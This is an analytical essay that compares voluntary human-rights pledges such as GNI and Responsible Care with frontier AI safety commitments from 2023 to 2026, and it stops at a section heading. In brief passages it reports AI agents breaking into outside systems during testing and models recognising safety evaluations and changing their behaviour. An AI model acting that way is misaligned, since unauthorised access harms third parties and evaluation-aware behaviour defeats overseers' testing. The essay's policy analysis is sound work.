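# What the Record of Voluntary Human-Rights Pledges Predicts for Voluntary AI Safety Commitments

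## What technology companies promised on human rights and on AI safety

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. Since the mid-2000s, internet and telecommunications firms have pledged to respect their users' free expression and privacy, especially when a government demands censorship or account data. Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have pledged to test those models for dangerous abilities and limit the resulting risks.

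Technology companies' human-rights pledges and AI safety pledges have many mechanisms in common, including written principles, internal risk assessments, outside reviewers and public reports. The human-rights pledges have close to two decades of results behind them and the AI pledges about three years, so the human-rights record is one of the few sources of evidence on how the AI pledges might turn out. That record can be read as showing that companies stopped keeping their promises when doing so became expensive, or that the promises built habits and standards that would not otherwise exist. Either reading has to start from what the companies promised, and the two sets of promises differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

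### Free expression and privacy

In April 2004 Shi Tao, a newspaper journalist in Changsha, China, sent an overseas website a summary of official instructions on how the press should handle the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. He sent it from his Yahoo email account. Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities data that tied the account to him, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for leaking state secrets. In February 2006 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives questioned Yahoo, Google, Microsoft and Cisco about their dealings with the Chinese government. Yahoo's general counsel said that staff in China had to obey Chinese law.

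The hearing left the companies with a problem, because they could not realistically promise to break the law wherever a government made an abusive request, and a promise only to follow local law would have permitted what Yahoo did. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo spent two years working out a solution with human-rights groups, academics and investors, and in October 2008 they launched the Global Network Initiative (GNI). GNI now has more than 100 members, according to its own fact sheet, and company and non-company representatives hold equal numbers of board seats.

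Members accept a short set of principles and a longer set of implementation guidelines. A member company that receives a government demand undertakes, in outline, to do the following:

- Ask for the demand in writing, with its legal basis and the name of the responsible agency and official.
- Read the demand narrowly, so as to remove or hand over as little as the law requires.
- Go back to the officials for clarification or changes if the demand looks overbroad or unlawful.
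- Consider a challenge in court, or help from other governments and rights groups, if the demand conflicts with domestic law or international human-rights standards. The company chooses which cases to fight.
- Tell the affected users, where the law allows it.

Members also promise to consider such demands in advance by assessing how entering a country, launching a product or choosing where to store personal data would affect users' rights. Storage location can matter more than anything a company does later, because police find it harder to obtain records from servers outside their own country.

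The Global Network Initiative (GNI) looks for good-faith effort that improves over time from its members, who did not promise an outcome. A company can hand over data and still be within the rules if it insisted on the paperwork, read the order narrowly, and challenged it unsuccessfully. Outside assessors review each company's efforts every two to three years. The fourth round covered eleven companies, and GNI published its overall report in October 2023.

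GNI deals with two rights and mainly with one kind of threat to them, whereas the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply to every company and every internationally recognised human right. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, developed the 31 principles as a special representative of the UN Secretary-General, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. Under the principles, states must protect people from abuse, including abuse by companies. Companies should respect human rights, which at a minimum means avoiding harm to people and dealing with the harm they do cause. Victims should have access to a remedy. The Council's endorsement created no new law, so companies are expected, but not legally bound, to follow the principles, though many now say they accept this responsibility.

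In practice, a company's responsibility is mainly to carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and reporting the harm that its business may do to people's rights. The process has four steps. A messaging service about to enter a new country would first ask who could be hurt, and might find that the local police use message logs to trace dissidents. It would then act on the finding, perhaps by keeping fewer logs, check whether the change had worked, and report publicly on what it had done. The company ranks the dangers by how grave the harm is, how many people it would reach and whether anyone could undo it, not by how much it could harm the business. If the company has caused or contributed to harm, it should provide a remedy or help to provide one. Under the principles, a company caught between local law and human rights, as Yahoo claimed to be, should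 obey the law but look for ways to honour the rights as far as it can.

Ranking Digital Rights, a research project that the journalist Rebecca MacKinnon started at the think tank New America, has published scores of technology companies since 2015. Its researchers check each company's public policies and disclosures against a fixed list of indicators, such as whether the company explains how it handles government demands, publishes how many it receives, and tells users about them. Because the researchers use only public material, they can score companies that never joined the Global Network Initiative (GNI), such as Tencent, but they can't see what a company keeps private. A score therefore mainly measures disclosure, and reflects conduct only to the extent that companies do what they publish.

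### Frontier AI safety

AI developers made their first big joint pledge on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), giving priority to biological and cyber risks. They promised to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They also promised to share safety findings with one another, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish more about what their models can and cannot do.

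The companies did not say what test result would stop a release. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien on the research group GovAI's blog, identified this omission among several. The commitments did not require senior staff to see red-team results before deciding to launch, or guarantee that outside testers would get the version about to be released rather than an earlier one. Companies promised to release model weights "only when intended" but did not say how they would decide, which mattered because Meta was already letting anyone download and modify some of its advanced models for free. The promises about particular models also covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded products already on sale.

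At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which go much further than the 2023 commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the full text. Sixteen organisations signed, including all seven companies from 2023 and firms from South Korea, France, the United Arab Emirates and China. Each undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also agreed to say in advance what it would do if a model reached a threshold, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

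That last clause is the strongest promise in either the human-rights or the AI set. No GNI member ever promised to stay out of a country or withdraw a product at a stated level of danger. But the clause leaves companies a lot of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may change its approach as the science develops if it explains the change publicly. Signatories promised to be transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where publication would increase the risk or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. They also agreed to explain how outsiders take part in checking their adherence "if at all", so a company could comply by reporting that no outsider does.

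The Seoul signatories jointly promised to publish frontier safety frameworks by a set deadline. A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. A few firms had such policies before the summit. Anthropic published the first well-known example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December.

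OpenAI's April 2025 framework bases its safeguards on what a model can do. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice, meaning someone with only a basic technical background in the field, meaningfully more help in making a known threat than tools available in 2021 could. OpenAI tests new models for signs of this ability and promises not to release a model that has it without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring for users who keep trying. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new kind of threat. At that level, OpenAI promises safeguards during development as well.

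The promise is conditional, and the company writes the threshold, runs the tests or chooses who runs them, and judges the result. When the threshold is defined with a word like "meaningful", two honest experts could disagree about whether the same test data show that the model has crossed it. A GNI member's duties begin when a government makes a demand, which is much easier to establish.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

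On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Amazon and Microsoft, which had made both earlier pledges, did not sign. Infosecurity Magazine reported that, before the accord, Anthropic had admitted to four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation during testing, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

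The text runs to a single page plus signatures. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. The risks to watch include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems on their own.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
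3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of both and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The accord provides for more checking than the Seoul commitments but fewer consequences. Layers three and four give an outside auditor and a board committee standing roles that no earlier AI pledge gave them. However, none of the four layers contains a threshold or a promise to hold a model back. A commentary in the National Law Review lists other omissions. The accord provides for no penalty, supervising agency or government certification. It names no auditor and sets no auditor qualifications, independence test or audit method. Companies need not publish the audit reports, and the board committee has no instructions for what to do if an auditor finds something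 serious. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories say near the end of the accord that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law.

The government's own follow-up has been limited. In October Trump set up an interagency body, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the body adopted its charter on 15 October, which started the 120-day period, and asked the president's science advisers to evaluate three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

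Anthropic and OpenAI have described their steps in more detail than the other companies, and both began acting before the accord existed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in a September essay to embed outside evaluators inside the company. Eleven days before the signing, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the consultancy as the first partner, with each side expecting to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic admitted in the same post that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

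A more substantial arrangement followed on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the accord and the earlier promise, and announces "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR staff have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited arrangements. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk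 report, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to cut confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish what it hears from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

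Critics thought this fell well short of what OpenAI had promised in September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's pledge and spoke of "employee-like access". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may talk to, and that Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal chat, where an employee would learn much of what is going on. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

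OpenAI and its critics are partly judging the programme against different promises. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI presenting the programme as support for its commitments under the accord. thezvi thinks it plausible that the programme satisfies the accord but falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, because the accord sets no minimum level of access, so almost any serious contract with an outside tester would meet its third layer. Altman's pledge was specific enough for outsiders to see that the programme fell short of it. It is also hard to credit the accord with much of this, because both chief executives had made the more demanding promise more than two weeks earlier.

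The accord may matter more for the other four signatories, because it now has dates that outsiders can check. It had none until 3 December, when the task force met all six companies (SpaceX attended for xAI). The White House statement, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, listed what they had agreed. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have had its board committee meet to review compliance. The order is a little odd, because the auditor is due a month before the standards it would presumably audit against.

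### The pledges side by side

The table below compares GNI with the three joint AI pledges. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a remedy is something an injured person receives, such as compensation, an apology or the restoration of what they lost. But when the accord's signatories promise to remediate problems, they mean that engineers will repair a faulty control. No AI pledge in the table offers anything to people harmed by a model. GNI is only somewhat better. Its members accept the idea of remedy through the Guiding Principles, but GNI has no power to order a company to pay anyone.

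| Feature | GNI (2008) | White House commitments (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written standard | Principles and detailed guidelines, the same for all members | A shared list of promises, with no test result that would stop a release | A shared list; each company writes its own framework and thresholds | One page; each company sets its own minimum standards |
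| Self-assessment | Yes; companies report on their own implementation | Yes, through internal red-teaming of models | Yes, against the company's own thresholds | Yes, by an internal team |
| Outside assessor | Yes, every two to three years | Outside red-teamers test models; nobody checks compliance | Optional | Yes, but the company chooses the assessor and the accord sets no minimum of access |
| Publication | A public report on each round; detailed findings stay largely confidential | Models' capabilities and limitations | The framework and how the company carries it out, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets | None required |
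| Remedy for those harmed | Accepted in principle; GNI cannot order it | None | None | None |
| Penalty | At most, loss of membership | None | None | None |

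## The case for expecting voluntary AI safety pledges to fail

A company that breaks the Seoul commitments or the White House Accord faces no penalty under either one, and pessimists expect both to fail for this reason. They can accept that signatories are often sincere and that companies will do much of what they promised while it requires little sacrifice. But when keeping a promise requires a large sacrifice, such as holding back a finished model while a competitor releases a similar one, they argue that the decision will be made by the same executives who would have made it without the pledge. The public may even end up worse off if a government believes, because of the pledge, that it does not need to legislate.

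### Human-rights groups that gave up on voluntary bodies

Much of this argument comes from people who spent years trying to make voluntary human-rights bodies work. MSI Integrity, a research institute that grew out of a project at Harvard Law School's human-rights clinic, studied multi-stakeholder initiatives from 2010 to 2020. In these initiatives, companies and civil-society groups, sometimes with governments, jointly set standards for business and check whether members meet them. Its report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers 40 international initiatives, including Fairtrade International, the Forest Stewardship Council and GNI, and draws on hundreds of interviews and more than 1,500 pages of the initiatives' rules. The report concludes that "this grand experiment has failed" and that the initiatives did not protect people from abuses, hold companies accountable for them or give victims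 access to a remedy.

Most of the weaknesses concern what happens after a company signs. The researchers read the monitoring rules of the ten oldest and ten newest initiatives and found none that dealt with the full range of reasons a victim might stay silent, such as fear of reprisals or an evaluator who doesn't speak the local language. Most initiatives don't require unannounced audits. Of the 18 with the power to discipline members, only 11 publish a list of those they have suspended or expelled. Almost a third have no complaints procedure of their own. If a member disputes a finding, the process can stall, and a member that doesn't want to fix the problem can leave.

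This is stronger evidence that the initiatives were badly designed than that they had no effect. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effect on the people they were supposed to protect, and outside studies, mostly of farming and forestry, had mixed results, so MSI Integrity could not compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Only one of the 40 initiatives, GNI, dealt specifically with technology. MSI Integrity concedes that initiatives can achieve good results where member companies genuinely want to change, but argues that they could do little once that goodwill broke down, as it often did.

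Some of GNI's own members came to doubt it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights left in early 2016, although its co-directors had taken part in the negotiations that created GNI. The immediate cause was a deal with the telecommunications industry. Seven companies (Millicom, Nokia, Orange, Telefónica, Telenor, TeliaSonera and Vodafone) would spend a year as observers, without independent assessment, and then aim to become full members in March 2017, when GNI would start to assess them (Global Network Initiative, 2016). The centre was happy to have them as observers, but objected that GNI had fixed the terms of their full membership before its members agreed on what they could reasonably expect of a company under government pressure. It thought this would make it much harder for GNI to toughen its rules later.

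The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016) also charges that over the previous year GNI's board had retreated from examining whether companies complied with its standards. GNI's annual budget was well under $1 million, which is very little for a body that checks on companies the size of Google and Microsoft. Labowitz and Posner (2016), the centre's co-directors, wrote in their letter to GNI, *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, that the board and members had "insufficient appetite" to address these problems.

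The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, left GNI in 2013. Human Rights in China (HRIC), a founding member, left in July 2016. In its statement, HRIC (2016) stressed the need for meaningful compliance and rigorous accountability but praised GNI's work on surveillance and on making governments more transparent.

A similar departure took place in AI in October 2020, when Access Now, another digital-rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI, a forum where companies and civil-society groups discuss good practice. Access Now wrote that it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically, and that civil society's role was shrinking. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other technologies that enable mass surveillance, and recognised that the partnership would not take that position.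 So the resignation was partly about aims and would probably have happened even if every company had kept its word.

Resignation letters are a biased sample of members' views, because satisfied members rarely publish letters saying so. The NYU centre also said it still believed in GNI's potential and might return, which is hard to reconcile with the view that voluntary bodies cannot work. But the departures matter because, of everyone in these bodies, civil-society members have the most interest in catching companies that break their pledges, and the companies' influence grows as those members leave.

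### AI laboratories as their own judges

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies a similar criticism to frontier AI. The paper rates six arrangements for governing AI, among them the EU AI Act and the US regulation of medical devices, on six criteria from political theory. The scale runs from strong through adequate and strained to failing, where "failing" means that an arrangement does not meet the core requirement and has no working mechanism that could. Voluntary commitments by AI laboratories, including the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the companies' own safety frameworks, received these ratings:

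| Criterion | Question | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do the people subject to decisions get reasons that they could reasonably accept? | Failing |
| Accountability | Can an independent body see what the company does, make it explain itself and impose consequences? | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct, restrict or stop the AI system? | Strained |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected effectively challenge a decision? | Failing |
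| Subsidiarity | Do decisions sit at the level best able to make them? | Strained |
| Institutional resilience | If one safeguard fails, does another take over? | Failing |

The other five arrangements received one "failing" rating in total. Rost traces the laboratories' result to "self-referential opacity", meaning that the company under scrutiny also designs the scrutiny, carries it out and interprets the results. A law can remedy ordinary secrecy by forcing a company to publish what it knows, but publication helps much less if the company also chose the test, set the pass mark and decided that the model had passed. The paper's main example is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025. Outside observers thought the change weakened several commitments, but no outside body had the standing to object or demand a justification.

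Rost devised the framework and was its only rater, and acknowledges both limits. The accountability rating also looks out of date, because it relies on the claim that companies report on themselves without external verification. That is no longer true of Anthropic, since METR's staff now work inside the company. Anthropic chose METR, and METR still can't impose any consequences, but the arrangement looks more like "strained" than "failing" on Rost's scale.

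Völkerrechtsblog's *Digital Fiefdoms and Human Rights* (2026) makes a legal version of the complaint, arguing that human rights due diligence cannot cure harm that comes from the business model itself, as on platforms that manage gig workers through constant surveillance. Due diligence then becomes "cosmetic compliance", in which the company completes every step but the harm continues. An AI developer can likewise add a filter or run another test without much effect on its business, but withholding its best model would affect the core of that business.

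### When a company keeps a costly promise

The pessimists' argument depends on a simple comparison. A company that cares only about money keeps a promise when the cost of keeping it is less than the loss it can expect from breaking it:

*C* < *p* × *L*

Here *C* is the cost of keeping the promise, *p* is the probability that someone detects a breach, and *L* is the company's loss if that happens, for example from customers or staff leaving or from new regulation.

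Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has promised to hold back any model that crosses a danger threshold, and a new model has crossed it. Holding it back would cost $100 million in delayed sales. If the developer releases it, there is a 30% chance that outsiders find out, which would cost the developer $200 million. The expected loss from release is 0.3 × $200 million = $60 million, which is less than $100 million, so the developer breaks its promise. If the chance of detection rises to 60%, the expected loss is $120 million, and the developer keeps its promise. The two costs are equal when the chance of detection is 50%.

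The comparison explains why a pledge can appear to work for years before it fails. Publishing a safety framework and running some tests is much easier for a company than delaying a release, so even a small risk of embarrassment is enough to make it do them. A company's record of keeping easy promises is therefore weak evidence that it will keep hard ones.

Broken promises are also hard to detect. Somebody has to learn what the company did and then show that it broke the promise, which is difficult when the threshold is vague. Even the company might not know whether it has kept its promise. Rost cites evidence that frontier models can tell with close to 80% accuracy when they are undergoing a safety evaluation, and adjust their behaviour. A company that expects to break a promise can also rewrite it first. Everyone can see the rewrite, but openly changing a policy probably does a company less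 harm than being caught in a lie.

The loss may fall partly on other companies. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers. Suppose that the $200 million in the example is one developer's share of a $1 billion loss, spread equally over five developers because the public blames them all. At 30% detection, the industry's expected loss is $300 million and the delay costs $100 million, so the five developers together would want the promise kept. But the developer that has to pay for the delay still does better by breaking the promise, because its own expected loss is only $60 million.

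### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme let researchers test this reasoning on real companies. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public's opinion of the whole industry fell. In 1989 the industry's main trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. They had to reduce their pollution continually, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to verify the result. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had expelled nobody for poor performance when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000)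 examined what members had done.

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members, and they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would emit each year. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate, combined the scores for each company, and compared the progress of members and non-members.

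Members were dirtier than non-members for their size and type of business to begin with, and they improved more slowly. King and Lenox think the programme may have worked as a smoke screen, because a badly run company could join and look like the others. However, when they compared each company only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. This comparison relied on only the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it is not very informative. The safest reading is that membership did no measurable good and may have done harm.

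Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry did fall by nearly half over the period, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme did some good by pushing non-members to improve, but that improvement would make it look less effective when members are compared with non-members.

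In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later addressed a weakness in the first study, which is that companies choose whether to join. A company might join because it expects to have trouble cutting its pollution, and it would then do worse than others even if the programme helped. To account for this, they used reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant in question. For example, local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant might lead the whole company to join, making its Louisiana plant a member even though nothing had changed in Louisiana. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no reduction in pollution for a plant's size that they could credit to membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants emitted 7–9% more toxicity-weighted air pollution for their size than comparable plants outside the programme, a difference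 larger than the average plant's improvement in a year.

Under Responsible Care, as under the Seoul commitments, companies set their own targets, judged their own progress and faced little punishment for failure. Responsible Care had an advantage over the AI pledges, because federal law forced companies to publish the relevant data. It still failed, presumably because the code named no level of reduction, so no emissions figure could count as a breach. No comparable figures exist for the dangers of AI models, so an AI pledge could fail in the same way for years before anyone could prove it.

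The results are weaker evidence about the White House Accord, which provides for an outside auditor. King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs informed outsiders who can impose penalties, such as the government regulator of nuclear power. The chemical industry later moved some way towards outside checks. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Nearly all the data in both studies come from before those changes.

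### What the argument assumes

The best objection to comparing cost with expected loss is that the people who run companies have reasons besides money to keep a promise, and some have already acted on them. Rost, whose ratings are harsh, accepts that AI laboratories have invested more in safety than any law required and that several have delayed or restricted a release after their own tests. AI executives may also be more likely than chemical executives to keep their promises. King and Lenox contrast chemical companies, whose pollution hurt them mainly by damaging their reputation, with fishermen, who lose their own livelihood if they overfish. A developer who thinks that an AI model could cause a global catastrophe is closer to the fishermen, because he and his family would be among the victims.

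Pessimists can reply that the chemical industry tried social pressure too. Its association held thousands of meetings a year, partly so that leading companies could identify and pressure the laggards, yet members improved no faster than other companies. Pessimists can accept that conscience matters while denying that it reliably outweighs a large cost. That seems right to me, but it supports a narrower prediction than universal failure: some companies will keep some expensive promises, and outsiders will struggle to tell in advance which ones.

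The argument also depends on the loss from a discovered breach being small compared with the cost of keeping the promise. The $200 million in the example is invented, and the real figure could be far higher for a developer that relies on business customers' trust and on researchers who can easily find work elsewhere. If the loss were $1 billion, a 30% chance of detection would mean an expected loss of $300 million, and the developer would accept the $100 million delay.

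The chemical industry's record gives some reason to doubt that a valuable reputation is enough to make a company keep its pledge. Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, presumably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad name, yet membership brought no measurable improvement. A larger AI developer also loses more from a delay, so size alone doesn't ensure that it keeps its promise. If the delay costs $1 billion and getting caught costs $2 billion, the developer breaks its promise when the chance of getting caught is 30% and keeps it when the chance is 60%.

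## The case for expecting the pledges to do useful work

Defenders of voluntary pledges usually compare them with what would exist otherwise, which in many places is no rule at all, so they can accept much of the pessimists' evidence. Even if a developer abandons its pledge the first time keeping it would cost $100 million, the pledge could already have done some good by giving the industry a common standard, leading the company to hire people who test models properly, or showing legislators which procedures work in practice. Most people who argue that pledges help also want laws.

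### Ruggie's mix of voluntary and mandatory measures

When John Ruggie took up his UN post in 2005, globalisation had outpaced states' ability to regulate companies across borders, as Chow (2026) recalls in an essay for Shift, a nonprofit that works on the Guiding Principles. In a 2008 article, *Treaty Road Not Travelled*, Ruggie argued against responding first with a treaty that would bind companies directly. He argued that negotiations would be painfully slow while people were already being harmed, that they could undermine quicker measures, and that nobody had a good account of who would enforce the treaty against companies.

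Ruggie still saw a role for governments in regulating companies. The Guiding Principles begin with the state's duty to protect people, and in the official commentary he advised governments to consider a "smart mix" of national and international, mandatory and voluntary measures. He also warned them not to assume that companies always prefer state inaction.

In *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) suggest that law is generally better at setting a broad direction for AI, such as a duty to assess and reduce risks to people, while voluntary industry standards are better at solving specific technical problems because they are easier to update. The EU drafted its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and its AI Act before generative AI became prominent, and the researchers warn that both laws may struggle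 with the new risks. By contrast, the companies behind a technical standard for recording where an image came from can revise it as image generators change. The researchers allow for exceptions, such as a law that bans a particular use of AI.

Four of the paper's five authors worked at Google when they contributed to it, and Google has an obvious interest in standards that it helps to write. The ten insights are advice that experienced practitioners found themselves repeating, so they are informed opinions that nobody has tested against outcomes. Still, the division of labour is sensible, and it makes Ruggie harder to cite in defence of the AI pledges. His mix needs law as well as voluntary measures, whereas the White House Accord sets the general direction and leaves the details to companies, and both parts are voluntary. Ruggie's argument supports such pledges much better where a law backs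 them.

### Standards where no government has set any

Human Rights First (2014), an American advocacy group with a seat on GNI's board, argued that voluntary principles could fill gaps in the law when GNI published the results of its first assessments, of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. Tad Stahnke of Human Rights First said two decades of work with companies had taught the group that where governments are "unable or unwilling to regulate", companies, civil society and others should agree on principles themselves, and independent assessors should check whether the companies live up to them. The group said the three companies were the first in their sector that could back their public statements with a credible, independent review of their effects on human rights.

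Stahnke's argument is especially strong for the problem GNI dealt with, since a government that wants a journalist's emails is unlikely to pass a law that helps the email company refuse. But a government that worries about dangerous frontier AI models can regulate the developers on its own territory, so a lack of domestic rules is mostly due to a lack of will. Between countries, the obstacle is closer to inability, and companies can sometimes agree on a text before governments do. On 9 November 2026, the French presidency announced that seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, had signed a common text on informing others about known risks and planning ways to interrupt their models. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

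A shared standard is useful even before anyone enforces it, because it lets people compare companies and tell whether two of them mean the same thing. Allison-Hope and colleagues point out that companies in any industry can use the Guiding Principles' method of ranking risks by how badly they could hurt people. A bank that buys an AI system probably knows little AI safety vocabulary, but it may well know the Guiding Principles, so it can use those terms to discuss risks with the developer. Companies also save effort if they don't have to satisfy slightly different rules in many countries.

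The AI pledges have produced much less of this. Each Seoul signatory writes its own thresholds, so "high risk" at one company needn't match "high risk" at another. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared four open letters published between July and October 2026 and found plenty of demand for something better. Employees of frontier AI companies wrote one, which 1,386 people signed. The others came from a network of outside evaluators, researchers at two American think tanks, and a group of academics, civil-society organisations and technical experts based mainly outside the rich countries. All four letters treat independent oversight as essential, and three call for shared standards. But the groups organised separately, and relatively few people signed more than one letter. Pielemeier concludes that the field badly lacks coordination.

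Pielemeier directs GNI, which co-leads the project behind one of the letters, so it is unsurprising that he recommends bringing companies, academics and civil society together. His comparison still shows that people with quite different priorities want the same missing thing.

His colleagues Tewari and Hickok (2026) report in *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* on a more encouraging precedent, raised at a meeting that GNI co-hosted in February. Participants pointed to cybersecurity, where decades of collaboration between institutions produced common ways to classify software vulnerabilities and a habit of sharing information about them. They thought this had lasted better than any single set of regulations. The difficulty is that this collaboration took decades, while frontier AI developers have been making joint pledges for three years, and their models have changed enormously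 in that time.

### Staff and habits inside companies

A company that takes a promise seriously has to give somebody the job of keeping it. A GNI member that promises to interpret government demands narrowly needs lawyers who know how to do so and a rule that sends every demand to them. An AI developer that promises to test for dangerous abilities needs testers and time in the release schedule for their work. Once these are in place, keeping the promise is partly routine. If an executive wants to skip a test, the testers can also point to the company's public promise to run it.

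Defenders can make this argument in the pessimists' own terms of cost, detection and loss. Staff and procedures make a promise cheaper to keep and let more people notice if the company breaks it. If the developer in the earlier example had reduced the cost of a delay from $100 million to $50 million by planning for it, it would keep its promise, because it could expect to lose $60 million by breaking it.

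There is some evidence that pledges cause companies to act. The Seoul signatories had agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, as well as an update from Google DeepMind. It is hard to believe that five companies would have published their first frameworks at about the same time without the pledge.

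But publishing a framework takes little effort and doesn't show that the company's staff work any differently. Human Rights First similarly insisted in 2014 that the three companies assessed under GNI still had to adopt their assessors' suggestions, not just complete the assessments. Responsible Care is also a warning, because its long list of management practices brought no measurable improvement.

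The habits argument is therefore most convincing for work that staff can do without asking the company to give up much, like running a test or questioning a badly drafted demand. It is less convincing for decisions that executives make, like holding back a finished model. The 1,386 employees who signed the July letter seem to agree, since they asked the US government for help to "buy time to address emerging risks".

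### Trying out a rule before making it law

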